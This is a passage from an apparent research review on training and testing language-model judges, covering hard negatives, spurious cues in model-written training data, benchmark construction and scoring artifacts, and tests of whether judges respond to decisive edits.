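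MixDPO uses only the preferred answer from each hard pair and discards the hard negative, because supervised fine-tuning does not train on rejected answers.

Jin and colleagues got the opposite result, also while training a model to answer. They paired a correct solution to a school mathematics problem with one of four negatives, listed here from easiest to hardest: an unrelated answer, an answer to a related question, a wrong solution the model wrote at a high temperature, or a wrong solution it wrote at a lower one. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so mistakes made at a low temperature are closer to what the model normally writes. Each step towards harder negatives gave a better model. In a separate experiment on everyday requests, lower temperatures helped up to a point and then hurt, which Jin and colleagues think happened because the answers became too alike.

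The two results conflict less than they seem to, because "hard" means different things in them. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can look convincing, but checking it against an answer key shows that it is wrong. A close pair in UltraFeedback is two answers that a model rated nearly the same, so the rejected answer may be no worse than the chosen one. The trouble with close pairs could therefore be wrong labels again and have little to do with DPO. The wide-gap pairs probably also had better chosen answers, since a large gap requires one high rating. The wrong-speed answer about sunlight is hard in the useful sense, because the missing zero is easy to overlook but is a clear error once someone finds it.

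Neither study trained a judge. Likelihood displacement could well affect a judge trained with DPO on pairs of written judgments, particularly when the two judgments in a pair share most of their wording. It can't affect a reward model with a separate scoring layer in the same way, because that model's score is not the probability of a text.

### Does a judge need the hardest negatives, or the right order?

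Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, varied the difficulty of the negatives used to train an actual judge. Their judge was a reward model that scores texts about images. They froze a vision-language model and trained only a small scoring layer on top of one of its inner layers. The chosen text was a human caption, and the rejected text was the same caption with one, three or all of its colour, number, size and spatial words changed. All three versions used the same 21,521 images and captions.

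| Words or phrases changed | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| All (13.6 on average) | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Accuracy on the two image-judging benchmarks changed by less than a point even though the negatives became far easier. On the 181 general questions in VL-RewardBench, accuracy was 63.0% with the hardest negatives and 54.7% with the easiest, but the difference is 15 pairs in a single training run.

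Even the easiest of these negatives began as a description of the right image. Li and colleagues also tried irrelevant negatives, which were captions of other images. A version of the model trained only on those judged 99% of its training pairs correctly but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as the untrained model's 56.3%. A version trained mostly on altered captions of the same image scored 58.2%. The difference is small, but they found a similar one when the model judged pictures instead of captions. Their explanation is that irrelevant negatives teach a judge how well a text matches an image's topic, and an inaccurate caption can match the topic as well as an accurate one.

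So whether the negatives were on topic seems to have mattered, while further difficulty mattered little. The experiment on filling gaps in code had the same pattern.

Some developers use curriculum learning, which starts with easy pairs and moves on to hard ones, hoping to get the benefits of both. VA-Judger trains in this order. Huang and colleagues argue that a judge given only near-ties may never learn the required format, while a judge given only easy pairs may learn to recognise which generator made each clip. Both worries are reasonable, but the researchers didn't compare this order with a random one. The MixDPO experiments included that comparison, and sorting the pairs from easy to hard improved the answering model.

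Ordering the training examples from easy to hard, or from hard to easy, changed the accuracy of Li and colleagues' judge by at most 1.4 points. This is unsurprising for a single scoring layer on a frozen model, because in theory such a layer has one best solution, which training can reach from any starting point. The order might matter more when the whole network is trained.

### Cues from the way negatives are made

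A hard negative can have a correct label and still teach the wrong thing. Li and colleagues prove a result that explains why. With β set to 1, the best possible score for a text is

score = log [ P(text among chosen examples) / P(text among rejected examples) ] + constant.

The formula has no separate term for quality. Anything more common on one side than the other changes the score. The proof assumes an idealised model with no limits on the scores it can assign, and it covers only the part of the loss that compares texts from different examples, so a real judge will follow the formula only roughly.

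Suppose that 60% of the good judgments in a training set begin by restating the question, compared with 20% of the bad ones, and that this habit is unrelated to anything else about them. Restating the question is then 3 times as common among good judgments as among bad ones, and not restating it is half as common, so the scores of judgments with and without the habit differ by log 6, or about 1.8. Between two otherwise equal judgments, the judge will prefer the one that restates the question 86% of the time.

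Having a model write all the negatives can easily create such a difference. Li and colleagues trained one scoring layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and when choosing the best of several captions, it consistently favoured ones with more invented detail. It had presumably learned to recognise human writing. Some of the model's captions may also have been better than the human ones, in which case wrong labels contributed to the result.

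*When Hard Negatives Hurt* examines the same problem in search. The researchers asked a language model to write passages that look relevant to a query but don't answer it, and trained a small search model on different sets of negatives. The table gives average scores out of 100 over four test collections.

| Negatives for each query | Score |
|---|---|
| 15 random documents | 62.81 |
| 15 documents found by word-matching search | 64.65 |
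| Model-written passages only | 1.71 |
| 15 found documents and 3 model-written passages | 63.05 |
| 15 found documents and 3 carefully written passages, with a change to the loss | 66.55 |

Fifteen random documents, the easiest negatives in the table, worked far better than passages written to be hard. This is probably because a search model trained only on machine-written negatives can do well in training by scoring machine-written text low, without having to tell one real document from another.

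Early in training on the mixture, a written passage counted for about as much in the loss as a found document. By the end it counted for less than 1% as much, because the model had learned to use the cue to identify written passages. The researchers also report that the gradient from these passages stayed the same size but drifted in direction, which interfered with learning. The constant size is hard to reconcile with the loss formula, in which a negative's gradient shrinks with its weight, unless they measured the gradients before weighting them.

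Many of the written passages weren't hard. When the researchers grouped all the texts by meaning, about 24% of the written passages fell into groups with no other kind of text. These passages were more likely than the rest to be generic background or off topic, like the empty reply about sunlight.

### Keeping everything else the same

The carefully written passages in the last row of the table come from the CausalNeg method. A model lists what a passage must provide to answer the query, then writes a passage that fails exactly one of these requirements, for example by naming a related but incorrect person or the wrong year. It is also given real documents so that it can copy their style. This cut the share of passages in groups of their own from 24% to 3%. The change to the loss discourages the written passages from bunching at particular similarity scores, which would make them recognizable.

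The researchers tested the two repairs separately on TriviaQA, one of the four collections. The plain mixture scored 53.16, compared with 56.75 for found documents alone. Better writing raised the mixture's score to 57.61, the change to the loss raised it to 57.11, and both together raised it to 59.02. Either repair was enough to undo the harm, but even with both, the gain over using no written negatives was only about two points.

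Li and colleagues' altered captions follow a similar principle with less computation. For example, a program changes "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence" and leaves the author, length and style unchanged. One processor core can build 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

But the full recipe also included edits that shuffled or replaced parts of a caption, which made the negatives about 5% shorter on average, enough for length to become a cue. In one benchmark category where length largely decides the result, the smallest judge scored 99.8% and a larger one trained by the same recipe scored 18.7%. The smallest judge tended to choose shorter texts and the larger one longer texts, and neither was judging what the category was meant to measure.

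Another limit of edits, according to Li and colleagues, is that a judge trained on them ranks texts by how unlike an edited text they look, not by how wrong they are. To train on real mistakes instead, they had a model write several outputs for each task, checked them automatically, and paired the model's correct outputs with its incorrect ones. A judge trained on these pairs chose better captions. The share that mentioned objects not in the picture was 5.1 points lower than for the model's default captions, while judges trained on edits had brought no improvement. However, the new judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two judges trained on edits. The improvement in captions may also be limited to mentions of absent objects, because the automatic check used the same measure as the caption test.

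For a meta-judge, the developer could take a sound judgment of the wrong-speed answer and have a model replace only the reason, so that the half mark stays but the stated fault is now the ellipse. The same model should also make a harmless edit to the good judgment, or the meta-judge will learn to look for signs of editing. As a quick test, the developer can hide the answer and ask a model which of the two judgments is better. If the model does much better than chance, it can tell them apart from something in the judgments alone. This may be legitimate, since a reader who knows the speed of light can reject some bad reasons without seeing the answer, but the developer should find out what the model is using.

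### A fault that survived every statistical check

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes an accidental cue in data for testing judges, which developers make in much the same way as training data. Two models, DeepSeek and Gemini, wrote a faithful answer and a false one about each of several hundred Turkish texts, and three judges had to pick the faithful answer. On DeepSeek's pairs, the judge GLM was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test. GLM appeared to judge much worse in Turkish.

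The evidence for this 32-point gap grew stronger over time. The gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı found a plausible explanation in GLM's training data, which was mostly Chinese and English. In a controlled experiment, GLM then got all of Gemini's Turkish pairs right, which suggested an interaction between the writer and the judge.

The real cause was a length limit that DeepSeek's writing calls shared with the judging calls. Judging needed only a one-letter reply, so the program cut DeepSeek's answers off after five tokens. When Ballı read the false answers, 81% were the start of a pleasantry such as "Of course", 12% were word-for-word copies of the faithful answer, and the rest were other fragments. With a limit of 300 tokens, GLM got all 80 new pairs right.

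Most of the supposed hard negatives were fragments that a judge could reject by their opening words. No judge was trained on this data, but one would probably have learned to do just that. The copies would have been harmful, because there is no good reason to prefer one of two identical answers.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. If a fault affects a share p of the items, the number needed to see at least one with 99% confidence is

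n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p).

This gives 13 items for a fault in 30% of the data, 44 for a fault in 10% and 90 for a fault in 5%. Someone who reads 20 items will therefore catch a broken program but will often miss scattered wrong labels. They also have to recognise that a label is wrong.

Negatives made by simple edits are easier to check, because a program can compare each one with its original. Ballı edited numbers in a set of 50 sentences but deliberately left 20 unchanged, and the comparison caught all 20. However, the comparison can only show that the text has changed. If an edit turns "150 million kilometres" into "149 million kilometres" in an answer about the Sun's distance from Earth, the negative passes the check, but the new answer is as good as the old one because the real distance varies by more than that over the year.

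## Does success on easy comparisons predict success on close ones?

Judges that do best on easy comparisons tend to be among the better ones on close comparisons too. Many of the usual tests are full of easy comparisons, though, and scores on these are a poor guide to how far a judge's accuracy will fall on close ones. Two judges with the same score on easy comparisons can be more than ten points apart on close ones. All the tests below measure judges, not meta-judges, although one used meta-judges to label its items.

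### A better style and the wrong question

LLMBar is an early test of whether a judge checks answers against the request or just rewards good style. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe its 419 pairs of answers in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They took 100 "natural" pairs from existing collections and removed or rewrote any pair in which neither answer was objectively better. They designed the other 319, the "adversarial" pairs, to fool a judge.

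The largest adversarial group has 134 "neighbour" pairs. Zeng and colleagues made them in five steps:

1. They took a request and searched the same collection for the most similar request that still had a clearly different meaning.
2. A weak model answered the original request. This became the chosen answer.
3. A stronger model or a person answered the neighbouring request. This became the rejected answer.
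4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two answers in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right.
5. The researchers checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected them where necessary.

The Self-Taught Evaluator uses a similar related-question method, but one model writes both answers. In LLMBar, the better writer usually produces the rejected answer. In one pair, the question is the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The chosen answer is just "96", while the rejected one explains how to find the surface area of any cube but never gives a number.

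The table gives accuracy in percent. All but the last two rows use a plain prompt that asks only for a verdict.

| Judge | Natural pairs | Neighbour pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0 | 19.0 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0 | 38.1 |

On the neighbour pairs, LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT chose the wrong answer about four times in five. Random guessing would be wrong only half the time, so both models systematically favoured the wrong answer, presumably because it was better written. ChatGPT's score is low partly because the fourth step removed most of the pairs that ChatGPT judges got right. LLaMA-2 was not used in that step and did almost as badly, though it may share some of ChatGPT's preferences.

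LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 make the better comparison for this reason. They are 5 points apart on natural pairs and 32 on neighbour pairs. A developer with only the natural pairs would have ranked the two models correctly but greatly underestimated the gap between them on neighbour pairs.

The two items in a neighbour pair are not close in quality. Two researchers who had not written the pairs agreed with each other on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs and 18 of 20 natural ones. The pairs are hard for a judge that relies on style but fairly easy for a careful reader.

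GPT-4's failures also came partly from the prompt. The best prompt had the judge prioritise how well each answer followed the request, write its own criteria, and answer the request itself before comparing. It raised GPT-4's accuracy on neighbour pairs by 21 points, but ChatGPT's only from 18% to 38%, still below chance. Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict did not help, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished answer.

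They also tried asking GPT-4 directly for a bad answer that looked good, but most of the answers were either correct or obviously wrong. In one that was supposed to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. This supports the suspicion that the Self-Taught Evaluator's weaker recipe, which also asked a model for bad answers, tended to produce ones that were too easy to reject or mislabelled.

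### Why scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare

JudgeBench, published in 2025, makes its pairs hard in another way, by having the same model write both the right and the wrong answer in each pair. The judge can't use topic or authorship to tell them apart, so it has to find the mistake or solve the problem. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts, and most of its items set one good answer against three bad ones instead of one, so guessing scores 25% on those items.

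Scores on both are much lower than on the original RewardBench, which mixes easy and hard pairs. But some of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose that a judge prefers the good answer to any single bad one 90% of the time, and that its mistakes are independent. It then beats all three bad answers with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

The score falls by 17 points although no comparison has become harder. The average fall from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 is about 20 points. The format could explain a good part of that 20-point fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because real mistakes are probably not independent.

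JudgeBench has a similar complication, because a verdict counts only if the judge reaches it in both orders. Untrained Llama-3.3-70B scored 48.6% in Whitehouse and colleagues' tests. If its mistakes in the two orders were independent, it was right about 70% of the time in each order. That would put it about 15 points below its 85.4% on RewardBench, rather than the 37 points between the reported scores.

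### The same judges on easy and hard items

A cleaner comparison tests the same judges on easy and hard items in one format. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with 3,486 items. Each item has a request, a model's answer and one criterion drawn from the request, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

Four judges first checked all of an answer's criteria at once. The researchers threw out every criterion on which the four agreed, so even the easy part contains nothing as obvious as the pasta recipe. The judges then checked the rest one at a time, and the 2,034 items on which they now agreed became the easy part. For the others, two meta-judges, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which both meta-judges agreed became the hard part.

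Pan and colleagues tested four judges on both parts. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the answer meets and its accuracy on criteria that the answer doesn't meet, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 | 26.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 | 13.7 |
| o3-mini | 87.2 | 70.2 | 16.9 |
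| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | 28.4 |

Qwen3 is level with gpt-oss on the easy part but 12 points behind it on the hard part. It is ahead of o3-mini on the easy part but 6 points behind it on the hard part. A developer who chose by the easy scores could well have picked Qwen3, which ranks third of the four judges on the hard part, where the choice matters. GPT-4o came last on both parts, so the easy part did identify the weakest judge.

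Wrong labels probably account for some of the drop. On a separate set of 506 items that people had labelled, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. On the disputed items, the meta-judges' shared verdict was right 85.4% of the time. Suppose that the labels in the benchmark are about as good, and that a judge is truly right on 90% of items in both parts. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels, its measured scores are

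easy: 0.9 × 0.966 + 0.1 × 0.034 = 87%,
hard: 0.9 × 0.854 + 0.1 × 0.146 = 78%.

The second term in each line counts items where the judge and the label agree because both are wrong. Label errors alone would then produce a drop of nine points. That would account for most of gpt-oss's drop but only a third of Qwen3's or GPT-4o's, and it would not explain why the judges differ so much.

o3 scored highest on the hard part, at 84.8%, but this result is partly circular because o3 helped write the labels. DeepSeek-R1 also helped, and its verdicts as a meta-judge match every hard label by construction. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 73.6% on the same items when it judged the answers without seeing other judges' reasons, so reading those reasons apparently changed many of its verdicts. On the 506 labelled items, the meta-judges also did better on disputed cases than a majority vote of the four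 judges (69.5%) or the best single judge (79.9%), though the procedure could leave out cases on which the two meta-judges disagreed.

### How a few weak systems raise a correlation

Developers also check a judge by having it rank whole systems, such as chatbots, and comparing its ranking with people's. AlpacaEval has a reported correlation of 0.98 with a ranking from human votes. A judge can reach a correlation that high without being able to tell which of two good systems is better.

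Suppose that people and a judge both score five systems out of 100.

| System | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 71 |
| B | 71 | 73 |
| C | 72 | 70 |
| D | 73 | 72 |
| E | 20 | 20 |

The judge does no better than chance at ranking the first four systems. It puts three of the six pairs in the right order, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns is exactly 0. Adding system E raises the correlation to 0.998, only because E is much worse than the others and the judge scores it that way.

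Measures based on order are harder to inflate. Kendall's τ (tau) is, if we ignore ties,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

For the first four systems τ is 0, and adding E raises it only to 0.4. If we add three more weak systems, which people and the judge both score at 30, 40 and 50, the judge gets 25 of 28 pairs right and τ reaches 0.79, although the judge still does no better than chance on A to D.

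In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in the automatic tests that developers use. They took the May 2024 human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and recalculated τ using only pairs of systems with close scores on the automatic test.

| Test | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
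|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2, again ignoring ties. For AlpacaEval, that share is 93% over all pairs and 60% over pairs of systems less than 2 points apart. Xu and colleagues chose 2 points because recent papers typically report improvements of about that size.

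A good judge can still have a low figure for close systems, because the test gives these pairs nearly equal scores, which makes them hard to order reliably, and the human ranking has errors of its own. But the low figure does mean that a small difference in scores is weak evidence. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, training the judge raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 35.5% to 39.4%. AlpacaEval correctly orders about three in four pairs of systems that are less than 5 points apart, so that result is encouraging but far from certain.

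Easy comparisons cause a second problem here. AlpacaEval scores a system by how often its answers beat those of one fixed opponent. If the opponent is so strong that two systems always lose to it, both score 0, and the scores don't show which is better. For much the same reason, a preference pair that a judge always gets right gives almost no training signal. Xu and colleagues tried 20 opponents, from weak to strong, and none solved the problem. For systems less than 2 points apart, the average τ was between about −0.01 and 0.14 whatever the opponent's level.

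### Texts damaged by degrees

Human rankings are expensive, so some researchers create texts whose order of quality they already know. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had a language model rewrite good reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). The title uses "meta-judge" in an unusual sense, since the model writes test material and doesn't evaluate judgments. A good evaluator should give lower scores as the damage increases. The evaluators tested were older automatic measures such as BLEU, ROUGE and COMET, not model judges.

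Eigler and colleagues tested each evaluator twice. The first test measured how well its scores tracked the level of damage, and the second measured how well its scores tracked human ratings of real outputs. The first test is useful only if it ranks the evaluators in the same order as the second, so they calculated the correlation between the two sets of results, which they call the meta-correlation. The ranges below cover three models that did the damage, with and without examples in the prompt.

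| Task | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Summarising news | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translating English into Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translating English into Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |
| Translating Czech into Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |

Artificial damage was a good substitute for human ratings in question answering and a poor one in most of the translation tasks. For summaries, the result depended heavily on which model damaged them.

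Eigler and colleagues suggest that English-to-Czech translation is difficult because the competing systems are all good, so evaluators have only small differences to detect. They expect less trouble with languages such as Icelandic, where the systems vary more. This explanation fits the results on close systems, but their own figures hardly support it, since the results for Icelandic were about the same as for Czech.

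The high figure for Ukrainian is misleading. The standard version of ROUGE removes Cyrillic letters, so it fails on Ukrainian text. It did badly on both tests, which made the two rankings agree, as system E did in the example. The same effect may have raised agreement elsewhere to a lesser degree, because BLEU tended to do badly on both tests and the researchers counted several settings of each measure as separate evaluators.

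An evaluator's score also depends on how far apart the compared levels are. Six levels make 15 pairs, and only five of those are neighbours. An evaluator that always orders the other ten correctly and guesses at random on the neighbours would get 83% of all pairs right on average, with a τ of 0.67. Reporting results for neighbouring levels separately would show that it can't tell them apart.

A developer could test a meta-judge this way by damaging a sound judgment of the wrong-speed answer. The mildest damage might make the reason vague ("there is an error in the speed"), stronger damage might replace it with the remark about the ellipse, and the strongest might replace it with a complaint about salt. A single score over all the levels would mostly reflect whether the meta-judge rejects the complaint about salt.

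### From weaker models' mistakes to stronger ones'

Models keep improving after a developer has trained a judge to evaluate them. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on weaker models' answers prepares a judge for stronger models' answers. They used difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The weaker models solved about 25% of the problems in a single attempt, and the stronger ones about 45%. Each pair the judge compared had a right and a wrong solution by the same model.

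They trained each of three models as a judge in three ways: on good judgments only, on pairs of good and bad judgments with DPO, and on both together. The table shows the nine judges' average score on problems outside the training data. Scoring is the same as in JudgeBench, so guessing gives 25%.

| Training | Tested on weaker models' solutions | Tested on stronger models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
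| None (three models) | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Weaker models' solutions | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Stronger models' solutions | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Every judge trained on weaker models' solutions did worse on stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points and by 3.6 on average. Singh and colleagues conclude from this that judges struggle with newer models' answers. But the untrained models also dropped by 3.5 points, so the stronger models' mistakes seem to be a little harder for any judge to find, and the drop is not obviously due to the training.

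The other comparison in the table is more informative. Training on weaker models' solutions raised accuracy on stronger models' solutions by 19 points, about four fifths of the 23-point gain from training on the stronger models' own solutions. This is encouraging for a developer who can only get somewhat easier negatives, but every wrong solution here was a serious attempt at the right problem. The two groups of models were also not very far apart, and a wider gap might reduce the gain further.

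The training method affected how much a judge gained from the harder material. When judges trained only on good judgments, switching to stronger models' solutions added 0.3 to 2 points on those solutions. When they trained with DPO, alone or in combination, the switch added 4 to 7.6 points. One possible reason is that DPO also trains on bad judgments, which may contain more of the relevant mistakes when the solutions are harder, but the experiment didn't test this.

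Having seen a problem in training raised the judges' scores more than having seen the solution did. Judges trained on the weaker models' solutions scored 4.6 points higher on average on new solutions to problems from their training data than on new problems. For the untrained models the difference was less than one point, so the two sets of problems were about equally hard. Testing a judge on new solutions to problems it was trained on will therefore overestimate how well it judges solutions to new problems.

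### Choosing between research proposals

Unlike the mathematics problems above, research decisions don't have answers that a program can check, and current models do poorly on them even when the better option is fairly clear to people or in hindsight. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asks models to choose between two branches of a long piece of work. Fourteen models averaged 58.1% on engineering choices whose recorded outcomes were clearly different and 50.9% on the equivalent research choices. They averaged 35.9% on another type of engineering choice, which involves a detour. That is well below chance, so the models systematically favored the wrong branch.

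*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so models couldn't choose based on differences in authorship. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart by one researcher who was strongly confident about both.

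These comparisons were therefore not close, at least to the person who supplied the label. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. People, too, agreed more when the gap was wider. Among confident judgments of proposals written for the same prompt, agreement with other researchers rose from 68% to 83% when Baig and colleagues required a gap of two points instead of one.

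The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score of 60% is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 5.1 percentage points,

which gives a 95% range of about 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse just 50 proposals and one unusual proposal can affect up to ten of them. The estimate for people comes from 85 pairs and has a range of about 68% to 86%. So the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, while the gap between Fable 5 and a coin is doubtful.

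It is even more doubtful because Fable 5 was the best of many judges. Suppose 19 judges each had firm preferences unrelated to quality. Each would have about a 3% chance of reaching 60% by luck, and if their preferences were independent, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Real models share many preferences, which lowers that figure. Luck is also a less likely explanation because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time.

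One of the models' weaknesses involves relevance. Each proposal responded to a prompt that described a research problem, and the instructions told judges not to dwell on how well it answered that prompt, but the models did so anyway. When both proposals responded to the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations rested on fit with the prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs. Both proposals in a same-prompt pair are on topic, so fit with the prompt no longer separates good from bad.

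Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the explanations that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is another shortcut.

The other 18 models all scored between about 40% and 60%, a range that guessing could easily produce on 92 pairs, so small differences between them mean very little. Halving the sampling error would take about 370 pairs from many more proposals.

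## Does a judge notice when only the decisive detail changes?

Even in a close comparison, the two answers usually differ in wording, length and layout as well as in quality, so a judge can pick the better one for the wrong reason. A stricter test changes only the detail in an answer that determines the correct verdict, then checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Researchers developed such tests for older language models and have recently applied them to judges. None of the tests below involves a meta-judge.

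### Labels that half the input gives away

Part of the motivation came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentence alone. It labeled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

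The classifier had learned the workers' habits. Many workers wrote contradictions with words like "nobody" and "no". The word "cat" also pointed to a contradiction, probably because many of the captions described dogs. Models that read both sentences seem to have relied on the same habits. The best of them scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, though some of those may be harder for other reasons.

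Deleting the easy items can create a new cue. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Having models write the sentences doesn't help either, since their writing has its own patterns. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on the second sentences in one model's data worked much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share some of these patterns.

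### Distractors and contrast sets

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested 16 models that answered questions about a paragraph. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. If the question was which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence might say that a man called Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. The models' average score fell from 75% to 36% when the most damaging of up to five candidate sentences was used. With one candidate picked at random, it fell to about 47%, while people's score fell only from 93% to 89%.

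The models relied on words shared between a sentence and the question, much as the dialogue evaluators relied on words shared between a reply and the conversation. Training on paragraphs with distractors raised one model's score on them from 35% to 70%, but most of this gain disappeared when Jia and Liang put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different false answers. The retrained model then scored 39%, compared with 34% for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual false answers.

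Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small edits to test items from ten datasets. Unlike distractors, which leave the correct answer unchanged, these edits usually changed it. One edit, for example, turned "two dogs" into "three dogs" in a sentence about a pair of photos. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. The table gives three of the results in percent.

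| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is this sentence true of these two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Each set of film reviews has one original and one edited version with opposite labels, so a model that gives both the same label gets exactly one right. The model mislabeled 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions, which adds up to 22.0%, and it failed 22.2% of the sets, so hardly any set can have contained two mistakes. In nearly every failure, then, the model gave both versions the same label even though the edit had reversed the review's meaning.

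People did about as well on the edited reviews (93.9%) as on the originals (94.3%), so the edits had not made the reviews confusing. Gardner and colleagues wrote their edits without looking at any model's output, because edits tuned to one model's mistakes mostly measure that model's quirks. They also point out that a model can have faults that a contrast set doesn't reveal, since nobody can write every possible edit.

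### Two edits to the sunlight answer

The good answer in the sunlight example, which earns a full mark, might read: "Light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second and the Sun is 150 million kilometres away, so sunlight takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds."

- **An edit that changes the correct verdict.** Delete one zero from the speed. The time is still right but the working is now wrong, so the answer earns half a mark.
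- **An edit that does not.** Put the distance before the speed and write the time as 500 seconds. Much of the sentence has changed, but the answer still earns a full mark.

A good judge changes its verdict after the first edit, which alters the decisive detail, and keeps it after the second. It can't rely on the size of an edit to tell whether the verdict should change, because the first edit changes only one character.

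Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a set of tests for language software called CheckList, which includes both kinds of edit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, adapted the pair to judges and defined two numbers:

Invariance (S) is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it, and sensitivity (R) is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it.

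A judge is useless if it awards half a mark to everything (S = 1, R = 0) or changes its verdict after every edit (S = 0, R = 1). Most research on judges' biases measures something like S, such as whether a verdict stays the same after a change in length or layout, so it can't distinguish an excellent judge from one that never changes its verdict.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single number can replace S and R. This seems too strong, because S + R − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that never changes its verdict, always changes it, or changes it at random, however often. But the sum doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes, so it is still better to report both S and R. R counts any change, even in the wrong direction, so a judge that raised the mark when the zero disappeared would count as sensitive.

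### Seven judges and two kinds of exaggeration

Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven judges that assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed how much the claim covered (its scope), for example by turning a result about one river basin into a result about all of them. Others changed how firmly it was stated (its strength), such as by deleting "may".

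A model might share the judges' blind spots, so people decided which edits should change the verdict, and the models that wrote and checked the edits came from different families than the judges. One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts and style had stayed the same. Three people then compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. Of 478 edits, the study kept 246 that changed the claim and 96 harmless ones.

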